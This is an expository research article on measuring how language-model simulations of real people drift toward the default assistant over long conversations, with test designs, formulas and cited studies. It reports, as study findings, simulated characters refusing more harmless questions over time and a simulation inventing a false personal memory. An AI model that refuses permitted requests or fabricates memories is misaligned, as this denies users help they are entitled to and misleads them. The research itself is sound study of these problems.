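# Measuring whether a language model simulating a real person drifts from that person

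## What it means for a simulation to drift from a person

Researchers and companies use language models to speak as specific real people, such as a survey respondent, a public official, the user or a dead parent. The real person is the target person, and the model speaking as them is the simulation. A simulation's fidelity is how closely its words, beliefs and choices match the target person's in the same situation. Drift is a change in fidelity as a conversation goes on. It needs to be measured separately from initial fidelity, because a simulation can be wrong from its first reply without drifting, or pass a short test and then drift badly.

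Suppose that a man builds a simulation of his sister from their old messages. The first replies have her jokes, her missing capitals and her habit of answering long questions with one word. An hour later, he mentions a bad day at work. The reply assures him that his feelings are valid, suggests some things to try and asks whether he would like help with anything else. His sister never wrote like that. Tan describes a similar tone in *Are AI clones the future of dating?*, where chats with AI clones of dating-app users were mostly dry, "like talking to a customer service chatbot". Most evidence of gradual drift comes from simulations of fictional characters. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran conversations of more than 100 exchanges and found that the characters' replies gradually became more like the model's ordinary ones.

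### How a simulation is made

The simplest method is to give the model instructions. The builder writes a profile of the person, or pastes in an interview with them, before the first message, without changing the model itself. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next*, a journalist meets an agent that a research team built from a two-hour interview about his life. These instructions usually appear only once. *Back in Style* (2026), a study of writing style in simulated users, points out that the model must then sustain the persona unaided for the rest of the conversation.

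With retrieval, software searches an archive of the person's messages at every turn for passages that resemble the current conversation and adds them to what the model reads. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) simulated their lead author this way, using an archive of 434,085 messages, of which he had sent about 39%. Each prompt contained about 31,000 tokens (fragments of words), and about 25,000 of those came from old messages. Most of the rest was a 2,400-word autobiography, and the remainder was instructions, a personality profile and notes on his writing habits.

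Further training changes the model's internal parameters so that replies like the person's become more probable. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with retrieval, using about ten years of a volunteer's private messages. Further training was better at matching the tone and brevity of everyday chat, while retrieval was better at matching opinions and preferences. Combinations of the two did best when people who knew the volunteer judged the replies.

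The choice of method may also affect how stable the simulation is. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated speakers in civic meetings and compared early turns with late ones on speaker attribution accuracy, which reflects how well simulated turns can be matched to the right speaker. The average absolute change in accuracy was 0.128 with instructions alone and 0.080 with further training. The change was smaller with further training in 12 of 18 comparisons, so this is only a tendency. A possible reason is that a simulated meeting looks more like the transcripts in the training data as it gets longer.

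These methods usually start from a chat model, which already has a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an account of where that character comes from. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. To continue a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum, it needs some representation of how the speakers think and write, so it learns to simulate many people. Post-training then reinforces helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". This refines one character out of the many, the default assistant, which a chat model plays when nobody gives it another role.

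In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character inside three models. They had each model play up to 275 roles and compared its internal activity across them. The activity varied most along an axis with roles such as bard and ghost at one end and consultant and reviewer at the other. The default assistant was close to the consultant end. They concluded that post-training ties a model to the assistant only loosely. They use "persona drift" to mean movement away from the assistant. When a model simulates someone's sister, the concern is instead that it will drift toward the assistant, which is called reversion.

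The assistant's preferences can also affect what a model writes as someone else. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) found that chat models' preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones shaped their predictions of what the user would write. Models with only pre-training showed little or no such effect. The experiment did not involve simulations of real people, but if the assistant's preferences affect how a model predicts its user, they could well affect how it simulates a real person.

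### Four questions that come apart

A tester can ask whether a simulation sounds human, follows its written profile, agrees with itself, and matches the target person. Consistency is agreement with the instructions or with the simulation's own earlier statements, while fidelity is a match with the person. A simulation can do well on any of the other three questions without matching the person.

Sounding human is the easiest quality to separate from sounding like a particular person. Guo and colleagues asked seven friends of the volunteer and five strangers to rank real and simulated replies by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. The strangers, who had only a basic profile to go on, preferred one simulation's replies to the real ones, while the friends ranked the real ones first. When asked whether big cities or small ones were more appealing, the volunteer picked big cities outright.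 The model with further training gave an answer that many people would give: "Ah, that's a tough one. Both have their own appeal! What about you?" These were single replies, so they show an error that was present from the start and can't be used to measure drift.

A simulation can follow its profile exactly and still be a poor likeness of the person. In *Synthetic afterlives*, Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025) studied services that make chatbots of the dead. When the researchers supplied more information about themselves, the bot repeated their exact phrasing in stiff, scripted replies, according to King's College London's account of the trials, *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* Those replies would get a nearly perfect score if they were judged against the profile.

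Instructions can make a simulation less faithful to the person. Wellyanto and colleagues told their model to stay on topic. When one of the author's friends called the other party incompetent during a ten-minute chat, the lack of reaction made the friend suspicious, because the real man "would've pushed back". The researchers suspect that the instruction may have discouraged disagreement. In the same prompt, they told the model not to repeat messages, but friends still complained of repetition.

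Much of the research on long conversations measures consistency but calls it drift or fidelity. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes persona drift as a progressive divergence from the *assigned role*. Luz de Araujo and colleagues use the word fidelity, but they score whether replies fit a character's background and style and avoid out-of-character remarks. This is reasonable for a vampire from a novel, since nothing about the character exists beyond the written record. But a real person, such as someone's sister, has a life outside her profile, so a simulation can fit the profile and still drift from her.

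Self-agreement is even weaker evidence. When the journalist in Scientific American asked his agent for an embarrassing memory, it made up a story about losing his balance at a college party and landing on a table of snacks. If the agent had given the same story every time anyone asked, its answers would have been perfectly consistent but false.

The journalist's case also shows that a simulation can match a person in some ways but not others. In the study behind his agent, more than 1,000 volunteers and their agents took a long-running American opinion survey, and the agents' answers were close to the volunteers' on average. The journalist's agent gave an answer about God that was not far from his own view, but the first thing he noticed was that it did not talk like him. Beliefs and style therefore need to be measured separately, because either could drift while the other stays the same.

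### Fidelity at a turn, and its change

The definitions can be made exact. At turn *t* the simulation receives a message, together with the conversation so far, and produces a reply. Luz de Araujo and colleagues set up their experiments in these terms. With a real person the definition needs one more ingredient: what the target person would say to the same message after the same conversation. Fidelity at turn *t*, written *F*(*t*), is the closeness of the simulation's reply to that, on whatever the tester has chosen to measure (wording, a stated belief, a decision). Drift by turn *t* is then

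*D*(*t*) = *F*(*t*) − *F*(1),

which is negative when the resemblance fades.

Comparing the simulation and the person in "the same conversation" is difficult because by turn 30 the history contains 29 replies from the simulation, and the person might have written none of them. If the simulated sister has announced a passion for golf, it is not obvious what the real sister would say next. A tester has to decide whether to ask the real sister to continue from there or to compare the two in a conversation she could actually have had. A simulation that has not changed may also get different scores for a question about breakfast at turn 1 and a question about God at turn 40. Testers therefore use probes, which are fixed questions asked at several points in a conversation.

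Scores along a conversation can take quite different shapes. The table gives made-up scores out of ten for four simulations.

| Pattern | Turn 1 | Turn 10 | Turn 20 | Turn 30 | Turn 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradual drift | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Sudden break of character | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Random variation | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Testing a simulation only at turn 40 doesn't show whether an error was there from the start or developed gradually. Correcting a constant error requires better information about the person or a better way of using it, whereas correcting gradual drift requires keeping that information effective as the conversation continues. A simulation that already sounds like a help desk in its first line can drift very little further in that direction.

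Subtracting the last score from the first would miss a sudden break in character. *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT* (2023) has an early example, though the character was not based on a real person. Researchers had ChatGPT correspond with email fraudsters while posing as a human. When a fraudster asked for WhatsApp details or for some action in the real world, the model would announce that it was an "AI language model". Requests like these can come at any turn. Some fraudsters carried on as if nothing had happened.

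Most set-ups pick each token partly at random, as Guo and colleagues did, so the same question at the same point in a conversation can get different replies. Luz de Araujo and colleagues turned this randomness off. Where it stays on, a tester has to ask each question several times at the same point to measure how much the scores vary by chance alone.

### The person varies too

Real people change, though the discussion so far has treated the target person as fixed. The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used covers 2013 to 2024 and 2,949 correspondents, including friends, coworkers, family and matches on dating apps. Hardly anyone writes to all of these in the same voice. A simulation that retrieves from the whole archive could pick a line that was authentic in one conversation but would be bizarre in the current one.

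How a person writes depends on when they are writing as well as on whom they are writing to. Guo and colleagues gave one of their simulations increasing amounts of the volunteer's message history, starting with the most recent year. Its replies shared more wording with the volunteer's real ones as the history grew to about eight years, but adding older messages lowered the scores slightly. The researchers suggest that old messages bring in outdated habits. This explanation is plausible, but a small drop for one volunteer is weak evidence for it.

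People also change within a single conversation. One friend in the study by Wellyanto and colleagues objected that the simulation used "let's gooooo" far too early, because the real man often uses it at the end. By turn 40 a person may have warmed up, got bored or lost their temper. A simulation that keeps exactly the same tone throughout may therefore become less faithful to the person, even though it is consistent.

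A simulated reply should therefore be compared with the range of replies that the person might give to this listener at this time. If someone's sister might answer an invitation with "yes", "ugh fine" or nothing until Thursday, each of these is faithful, and a test that accepts only the one she happened to send will overstate the error. For opinions, researchers can estimate the range by asking the person the same question again later. The share of matching answers is the retest agreement, which serves as a ceiling for fidelity. A simulation should also match how often the person gives each reply. When one author simulated himself, his friends noticed too many emojis and the same greeting three times in one chat. Any one of those messages could have been his, but together they exaggerated his habits, which is also an error, even though it moves the simulation away from the default assistant.

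### Who needs the measurement

Survey researchers hope to use simulations to study topics such as the spread of misinformation or the outcome of elections. When they average over thousands of simulated respondents, independent errors may cancel out. Errors from reversion would not, because reversion pulls every simulated respondent toward the same character. A long simulated debate could then end in an agreement that the real respondents would never have reached, and a researcher might report the agreement as a finding about the public.

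A personal agent acts or speaks for a living user, so if it drifts, it misleads anyone who takes its words for the user's. Landymore (2026), in *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself*, reports on a clone with a mother's personality and values, which her 15-year-old son could ask for advice while she was away. If the clone drifts from his mother, he gets a chatbot's advice presented as hers, though she can correct it when she comes home.

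Nobody can do that for a memorial chatbot, and the mourner's sense of recognition may not be a reliable check. A small study described in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) suggests that emotional fit may matter more than accuracy in making such a bot feel real. *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) interviewed 26 users of these chatbots and found that memories made with the bot came to blur with memories of the person.

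## How to design a test of drift over a long conversation

A good test of drift varies one possible cause and holds the others constant. If the man with the simulated sister chats for an hour and notes when the replies stop sounding like hers, he won't know why they changed. The cause could be the shift in topic from jokes to his bad day at work, the model's exposure to an hour of its own replies, or the length of the conversation. Researchers have four main ways of varying one cause at a time, and have tried them mostly on invented characters, the default assistant and anonymous customers.

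### Repeating the same questions

The simplest design asks the simulation the same questions at intervals and measures how much its answers change. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, had one model play an invented person while another model talked with it. They asked the invented person three questions before the conversation began and repeated them as it went on: what values guide their decisions, how they cope with stress, and what motivates them at this stage of life.

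To compare the answers, they used a text embedding, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *A*₀ is the first answer, *Aₜ* the answer at turn *t* and *E* the embedding, then

drift(*t*) = 1 − cos(*E*(*A*₀), *E*(*Aₜ*)).

The cosine is 1 when the two lists, treated as arrows, point the same way. Matching answers therefore score 0, and no score can exceed 2. The area under the curve of scores summarizes a whole conversation. If the scores at turns 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the area is 3.25. If the same conversation had stopped at turn 10, the area would be 1.0, so areas are comparable only between conversations of equal length.

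This score measures consistency with the simulation's own first answers rather than fidelity to the person. Suppose the simulated sister first says that she copes with stress by keeping a journal, while the real sister copes by driving around. If the simulation picked up a hint from the conversation and changed its answer to driving, the improvement would count as drift. A tester who can reach the real sister should ask her the same questions and also plot the simulation's distance from her answers.

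The embedding can also miss a change in voice. Luo and Laban assume that it treats paraphrases as nearly the same, which suits a test of values. If so, a reply that kept the sister's opinion but lost her voice could get a drift score close to zero.

Asking a simulation to describe itself may also miss changes in how it behaves. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play invented people with different levels of ADHD symptoms in 18-turn conversations. Each model filled in a questionnaire about its character at turns 6, 12 and 18, and three of the seven also rated every conversation on a matching form for observers. Both forms run from 0 to 36. For the characters with the most symptoms, the self-ratings barely changed (28.2 to 28.4), while the observer ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0. A model can answer a direct question about its character by restating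 its instructions, but in ordinary talk it has to act on them without being asked. Some probes should therefore call for behavior. For example, telling the simulated sister about a bad day tests how she comforts people better than asking her to describe it.

### Cutting a saved conversation

Three questions are few enough to ask every few turns, but a survey or a set of knowledge questions may have hundreds. Luz de Araujo and colleagues kept the cost down by generating one long conversation, saving it and asking every test question after each of several cuts. For a conversation of *t* rounds (a user message and its reply) and *n* cuts, the cuts come after round

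*kᵢ* = ⌊*i* · *t* / (*n* − 1)⌋, for *i* = 0, 1, …, *n* − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 102 rounds and ten cuts, the model answers after rounds 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102. The cut at 0 is an ordinary test with no conversation before it, and supplies the starting score.

Suppose a tester has 200 questions. Running a fresh 102-round conversation for each question would take 20,400 replies, while reusing the saved conversation takes 102. Asking every question after each of the ten cuts adds 2,000 answers in either case, so reusing the conversation reduces the total from 22,400 to 2,102. The model still has to read the conversation before each answer, and the longest conversations in this study were 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, depending on the model.

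Saving the conversation also lets the tester ask each question on a copy and then discard it, so the probes don't disturb the original. If the tester instead asked the simulated sister about her values in the middle of the chat, the question might act as a reminder of the persona and hide the drift the tester is looking for. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona, repeated a few times in a conversation, slowed the decline of invented characters by 22 to 27%.

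The design's weakness is that hundreds of answers can all follow a single conversation, so a tester can measure precisely how the model behaves after that conversation but learn very little about how it would behave after another. Luz de Araujo and colleagues made two versions of each conversation, with the user's messages in a different order. A tester who wants to draw general conclusions about a simulation needs many more conversations, ideally on topics its users actually discuss.

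Conversations cut at different points also differ in both length and content. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, separated the two in a study of the default assistant during long coding sessions. They copied a session at several points and asked each copy a few unrelated questions, then asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns. They scored how assistant-like the answers were on a scale from 0 to 3. In one session of 1,242 turns, answers after the real text scored an average of 0.72 lower than answers after the filler, so length alone can't explain the difference. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the particular course of the session was not the cause either.

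Ding and colleagues found the gap already present at their earliest measurement. A tester who takes the first score partway through a conversation could therefore mistake early drift for an error present from the start. The tester could compare the simulated sister's answers after an hour of her brother's chat, an hour of a stranger's chat and an hour of filler. If her answers worsen equally after all three, length is the likely cause.

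### Comparing early and late stretches

A more natural design lets the conversation run freely and scores what the simulation writes unprompted, early and late, since people rarely ask each other to state their values in ordinary chat. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, a model playing a student with ADHD talked about the school day for 28 turns with another model playing a friend. After every four turns, four judge models saw only those turns, without the character's description, and rated them on 18 symptoms worth up to 3 points each. Across 200 conversations with no reminders, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

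Scores fell fastest at the start. Of the 20 points lost, 8 were lost between the first rating and the second. After that, according to the fitted model, scores dropped by about 2.4 points per interval, which accounts for the other 12. A tester who started rating later, or who fitted one straight line through all seven ratings, would have missed how steep the early drop was.

Showing judges separate stretches of equal length also matters. In *Stable Personas*, judges read the whole conversation so far, and the paper acknowledges that they may treat a longer text differently. Agreement between judges fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18 (1 would be perfect). In a follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), judges saw only the latest three turns at each rating. Ratings of the characters with the most symptoms still fell by 4.0 points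 out of 36, so longer texts don't fully explain the drop in ratings.

Changes of topic are harder to rule out. The follow-up also had a scripted version, in which the character answered fixed questions about three school situations in random order. The fall was 0.1 points in that version, compared with 4.0 in the free conversations. The script may have helped the model stay in character. Or the model may have stayed in character in the free conversations too, but had fewer occasions to show the character's symptoms once the talk had moved on from lessons and homework. The researchers accept that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right, and add that a script may bring out the behavior mechanically. The same difficulty would arise with the simulated sister if she swears mostly about her landlord and the landlord comes up only in the first ten minutes.

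A tester can reduce this problem by bringing the same few subjects back late in the conversation. When the model simulates a real person rather than an invented character, the tester can also compare early and late parts of that person's own long conversations to see how much the person changes.

### Replaying a real transcript

Suppose the builder of the simulation held back one long exchange between the man and his sister. A tester gives the model everything before the sister's tenth message and has it write that message. The tester then replaces the model's version with her real message and asks for the eleventh. In such a replay, the model always continues the real conversation, and the tester can compare each message it writes with the sister's actual one. If the model invents a detail, such as a passion for golf, that detail is removed before the next turn, so the tester never has to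 guess what she would have said after it.

In real use, the model continues from its own replies, so the tester also lets it do this from the same opening and compares the two results. Any extra error in this free run should come from the model building on its own output.

A language model learns from real text, but in use it continues text that it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias and have long argued about how much it matters. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) concluded that errors accumulate and that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts real text, does not capture this accumulation. An older result showed that the total error can grow with the square of the sequence's length, and *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) extends that result to dialogue.

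For example, suppose the model slips out of character on 2% of turns. In a replay of 40 turns, the real history replaces each slip, so the expected number of bad turns is 0.8. If each slip in a free run makes every later turn bad too, the expected number is about 13. Over 20 turns it would be just under 4, so doubling the length more than triples that number. Assuming that slips persist is close to the worst case, since a partner who says "you're being weird" may bring the simulation back into character.

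*How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?* (2025) made the comparison using characters rather than people who could be interviewed. Models chose a character's next action from a list, given the character's earlier actions. Accuracy dropped substantially when the model's own choices replaced the true earlier actions. Both conditions used the same questions and scoring, so the drop can be attributed to that replacement.

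Evidence from real people is harder to interpret. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) used real support chats from a telecommunications company to test models both on single messages written after the true history and on whole simulated conversations. They trained a classifier to tell real text from simulated text, where 50% accuracy would mean it could not tell them apart. For the simulator that human judges found most realistic, the classifier was 78% accurate on single messages and 98% accurate on whole conversations.

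Accumulated error is only one possible explanation for the 20-point difference. A whole conversation also gives the classifier many simulated messages to judge instead of one. In the whole conversations, the model also wrote the company's side as well as the customer's, and Veyret and colleagues warn that a poor partner can make a good customer simulator look unrealistic. A fairer comparison would score one message at a time in both conditions, for example a fifteenth message written from the true history and the fifteenth message in a free run.

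Even then, part of the gap between the replay and the free run would come from the replay's additional examples of how the sister writes. By the fifteenth message of a replay, the model has read fourteen of her real messages, so its fidelity may rise. A tester can check for this effect by giving the free-running simulation the same messages in its instructions.

Other researchers have compared whole free-running conversations with real ones, without the replay. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) wrote a description of the user in each of 700 conversations, most of which involved real users. A simulation based on that description then held the conversation again, and a judge model scored its resemblance to the original from 1 to 10. The scoring allowed for different wording because the assistant's replies changed the second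 time. This was a generous test, since the description came from the same conversation that the simulation had to reproduce.

A drift test should average the scores from all runs rather than report only the best, because a user, such as a man talking to his simulated sister, gets only one run. With an untrained description writer, the average score was 3.41 for a single run and 4.42 for the best of three.

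Some differences show up only across many conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared about 1,000 real dialogues with simulated ones on eight dimensions and found that simulated users tend to lack the friction that real users bring. The same approach could work for one person, given a large archive of their conversations. If the real sister misunderstands her brother in one conversation out of five and the simulation never does, only a comparison of many conversations will reveal the difference, because a single conversation without a misunderstanding is normal for her too.

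### Other things that change along the way

Matching real and simulated messages by what they do (asking, objecting, saying goodbye) is safer than matching them by turn number, because the two conversations can move at different speeds. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), real users gave on average 56% of the details of their task in the first message, and a third of their messages only repeated things they had already said. Chat models told to act as users revealed much more at the start. By turn 5, a real user may still be explaining the problem while the simulated user has nothing left to add.

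The conversation partner can also cause drift. Luz de Araujo and colleagues point out that when two models talk to each other, a tester can't separate the effect of the conversation's length from the effect of the partner. They used a fixed list of user messages to avoid this, although a user who never reacts is not very natural.

Luo and Laban studied one such effect, called echoing, in which a model takes on its partner's role. Human annotators found it in 82% of sampled conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini and in 19% of those between two copies of Qwen-Plus. They found none after the researchers changed the software so that each model saw its own lines in the history labeled as its own. A simulated sister who starts giving advice because her partner does looks the same as one who is reverting to the default assistant, but the cause may be how the software labels the transcript.

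Conversations also end at different times. The support chats in the study by Veyret and colleagues had between 3 and 49 turns, with an average of 20. Only unusual ones reach turn 40, perhaps because the problem was difficult or the customer stubborn. Mehri and colleagues let the simulated user end the conversation when satisfied, so one that is easily satisfied would leave few late turns to measure. A tester who compares the average of all first turns with the average of all fortieth turns is therefore comparing different sets of conversations. It is better to compare early and late turns within the same conversations, and to report how many lasted that long.

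Some software sends the model only the most recent messages, which can hide drift or create it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which tested long step-by-step tasks rather than conversation, found that models did better when given only the latest turns, because their input then contained fewer of their own mistakes. A short window might likewise keep a simulated sister sounding right while she forgets what her brother told her at the start. If the window also cuts off her profile, she will change suddenly, and testers will learn little from that change about how well the model holds a character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues checked that their longest conversations fit within each model's input limit.

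Finally, a score near the bottom of its scale has little room to fall. In *Stable Personas*, the characters with few symptoms began at 0.10 on the 36-point observer scale and ended at 0.29. This small change is weak evidence of stability because their scores could hardly have dropped. A tester should therefore report the starting score next to the change.

### A worked calculation

Suppose that a tester has a classifier that decides whether the sister wrote a given message, trained on conversations that play no part in the test. The tester runs it on early and late turns from her real conversations and from simulated ones. These are made-up results:

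| Share of turns attributed to the sister | Early | Late | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her real turns | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| The simulation's turns | 50% | 34% | 16 points |

The simulation's raw fall is 16 points. The sister's own late messages also become harder to recognize, perhaps because they are shorter or because she is tired. Subtracting her 4-point fall leaves a net fall of 12 points. The simulation also started 30 points below her, but this initial error is separate from the fall.

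A tester who subtracts is assuming that whatever made her late messages harder to recognize would lower the simulation's rate by the same number of points. The tester could instead divide the simulation's rate by hers, which gives 62.5% early on and about 45% later, a fall of nearly 18 points. Either method is acceptable, but the tester should choose one before seeing the results.

In a test with 36 real conversations and 36 simulated ones, and ten early and ten late turns from each, every percentage in the table would be based on 360 turns. If all turns were independent, each percentage *p* would have a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/360). The standard error of the 12-point estimate would be the square root of the sum of the four squared errors, which is 4.8 points. The 95% interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would be 12 ± 9.3, or about 3 to 21 points. This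 looks like clear evidence of drift because the interval excludes zero.

Turns in one conversation are not independent. If the simulation starts to sound like a help desk at turn 25, the next ten turns will probably sound like one too, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent observations would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a correction that grows with the correlation between scores in a group, until a perfectly correlated group counts as a single observation. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) applies the same idea to conversations and treats each conversation as the unit of analysis.

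The tester therefore calculates the fall separately for each conversation and measures how much the falls vary. Suppose their standard deviation is 36 points for the simulation and 24 for the sister. Dividing each by √36 gives standard errors of 6 and 4 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(6² + 4²) = 7.2 points. The interval is now 12 ± 14.1, or from about −2 to 26. It includes zero, so the tester cannot conclude that the simulation drifts more than the sister does. About 50 conversations of each kind would reduce the margin to 12 points. Taking more turns from the same 36 would help much less if the conversations really differ from one another.

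A cluster bootstrap gives a similar interval without a formula. The tester draws 36 real and 36 simulated conversations at random, allowing repeats and keeping all the turns of each conversation together, then recalculates the net fall. The tester repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* instead used a statistical model in which each conversation has its own starting level and rate of change.

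Replaying real transcripts can make the test more sensitive, because the sister and the simulation then reply to the same messages and the tester can take the difference between their falls on each transcript. If the correlation between the two falls is 0.5, the standard error drops from 7.2 to 5.3 and the interval becomes 12 ± 10.4, which excludes zero. But a replay can't show errors that build on the simulation's own earlier replies.

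All these intervals are approximate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard formulas are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, including when the data come in groups, and recommends a Bayesian model that represents the groups directly. The resampled unit must also match the claim. Ding and colleagues resampled positions within a session, so their interval for a single session doesn't cover variation between sessions. Similarly, 36 conversations with a simulation of one man's sister can support a claim about that simulation. A claim about simulations of people in general requires many target persons, and the tester would then resample the people first and their conversations second.

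## Reversion to the default assistant

A falling score indicates that a simulation has become less like the target person, but not what it now resembles. The simulated sister might start to sound like the default assistant, her brother or an exaggerated version of herself. Only the first is reversion, and the fullest evidence for it comes from simulations of fictional characters.

### Eight characters over 102 rounds

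Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven chat models from four families. Each model played eight fictional characters and no real people. The characters included the boastful hunter Gaston, the vampire Lestat, the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000.

Each character had two kinds of conversation, both 102 rounds long. In persona-directed conversations, the user interviewed the character about childhood, work and hopes for the future. In goal-oriented conversations, the user's messages came from real people's chats with language models, and included requests for a shortbread recipe and a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

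A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on knowledge of the character's background, style (including personality and values) and staying in character. On average all three scores declined, and they declined more in the goal-oriented conversations, where the model has to help the user while staying in character, for example by giving a usable shortbread recipe as a vampire. That difference remained when the researchers compared conversations of equal length.

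These scores measure loss of character but not the direction of the drift. To find the direction, the researchers interviewed each character at every cut in the saved conversation, using 44 questions about the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They compared the trait scores with reference scores for the character and with the scores of the same model playing no character. As the conversation went on, the scores moved away from the character's reference scores and toward those of the model playing no character, particularly in the goal-oriented conversations.

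The wording shifted the same way. A pattern-finding program identified word patterns that distinguished the characters' replies from the model's ordinary ones, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston and "As an AI" for the ordinary replies. During the conversations, the characters' patterns became rarer and the ordinary ones more common. After the full conversation, the program found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start, with a 95% interval of 36.5% to 45.7%.

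Refusals shifted only partly toward the default assistant's behavior. At first, the characters answered harmful questions more readily than the model did with no character, and this difference shrank over time, as expected under reversion. But the characters also began by refusing more *harmless* questions, and in the interviews they came to refuse even more of them. For example, when asked for Minnie Mouse's address after 102 rounds, the sarcastic teenager Juno refused in her own voice, while the same model with no character answered.

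Larger models lost less of the character, but the loss was statistically significant even in the largest. To check the judge model, one of the researchers scored 50 replies by hand. The two scores were identical for 64% of the replies and within a point of each other for 94%. This agreement is good enough for averages over many replies, but not for finding the exact turn at which a single conversation began to drift.

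It is an open question whether simulations of real people revert at the same speed as simulations of fictional characters. A model's training data probably includes a great deal about Michael Scott, but a model simulating someone's sister has only her profile and messages to draw on, so it could well revert sooner.

### Measuring direction as well as distance

A tester can apply the same logic to a real person by scoring each turn against both the target person and the unprompted model (the same model with no role). Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, worked out suitable formulas for a related problem, the pull of one chat model on another in a debate. They drew a line between two reference points and split each model's movement into a part along the line and a part off it.

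Let *P* be the person's scores on whatever the tester measures, *A* the unprompted model's scores and *Sₜ* the simulation's scores at turn *t*. The position along the line from person to assistant is

*r*(*t*) = (*Sₜ* − *P*) · (*A* − *P*) / ‖*A* − *P*‖²,

and the distance off the line is

*o*(*t*) = ‖(*Sₜ* − *P*) − *r*(*t*)(*A* − *P*)‖ / ‖*A* − *P*‖.

The dot means multiplying the two lists of scores entry by entry and adding the results, and the double bars mean length. The simulation is level with the person when *r* is 0 and with the assistant when *r* is 1. Drift is reversion to the extent that *r* rises after the first turn.

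In this made-up example, judges rate each message from 0 to 10 on how much advice it gives and how enthusiastic it sounds. The table lists ratings for the sister, the unprompted model and two conversations with the simulation that start out alike.

| Source | Advice | Enthusiasm | Distance from sister | Distance from assistant | *r* | *o* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sister | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
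| The unprompted model | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Simulation, turn 1 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Conversation A, turn 40 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Conversation B, turn 40 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

In conversation A, the simulation differs from the sister by 3.2 points on advice and 2.4 on enthusiasm. The assistant differs from her by 4 and 3, so *r* = (3.2 × 4 + 2.4 × 3) / 25 = 0.8. The simulation has moved most of the way to the assistant, which is reversion. In conversation B it has drifted just as far from the sister, but *r* is 0. It gives almost no advice and is far too excited, which friends have also noticed in a simulation of a real man. A test of fidelity alone would score the two conversations as equally bad. A test of enthusiasm alone would misclassify B as reversion, since its rating of 6.2 is very close to the assistant's 6.

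Both references can change during a conversation, so the tester should measure them at the same turns as the simulation. The unprompted model should receive the brother's messages and write its own replies. If it continued from the simulation's replies instead, it could pick up the sister's manner from them and no longer show how the default assistant writes. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran the model without a character through its own long conversations for comparison.

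The measure works poorly for a person who already resembles the assistant, such as a patient nurse who writes in full sentences, because the line is then so short that small changes in wording change *r* a lot. It is also hard to interpret when a simulation becomes bland, since a bland simulation gets closer to most other people as well as to the assistant. The tester can check for this by adding a few strangers' messages as further references. If the simulated sister approaches them as quickly as she approaches the assistant, she is losing her individuality in general and may not be drifting toward the assistant in particular.

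Text embeddings have hundreds of entries rather than two, so random differences in wording fall mostly off the line, and *o* will never be near zero. Computing *o* for the sister's own held-out messages shows how large it is by chance.

### Why a simulation might revert

#### Fading attention

The oldest explanation is that as a conversation grows, the model gives less attention to the instructions at the start. To write each new token, the model gives every earlier token an attention weight. These weights add up to 1, so the instructions must share that total with more and more text.

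Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether LLaMA2-chat-70B, a model now several generations old, keeps following its instructions during a conversation. They gave two copies of the model different instructions, such as always replying in French, and had them talk for eight rounds. At each round they replaced the partner's message with a probe, and a short program scored whether the answer followed the instructions. Across 200 conversations, the model followed its instructions less and less as the rounds went on.

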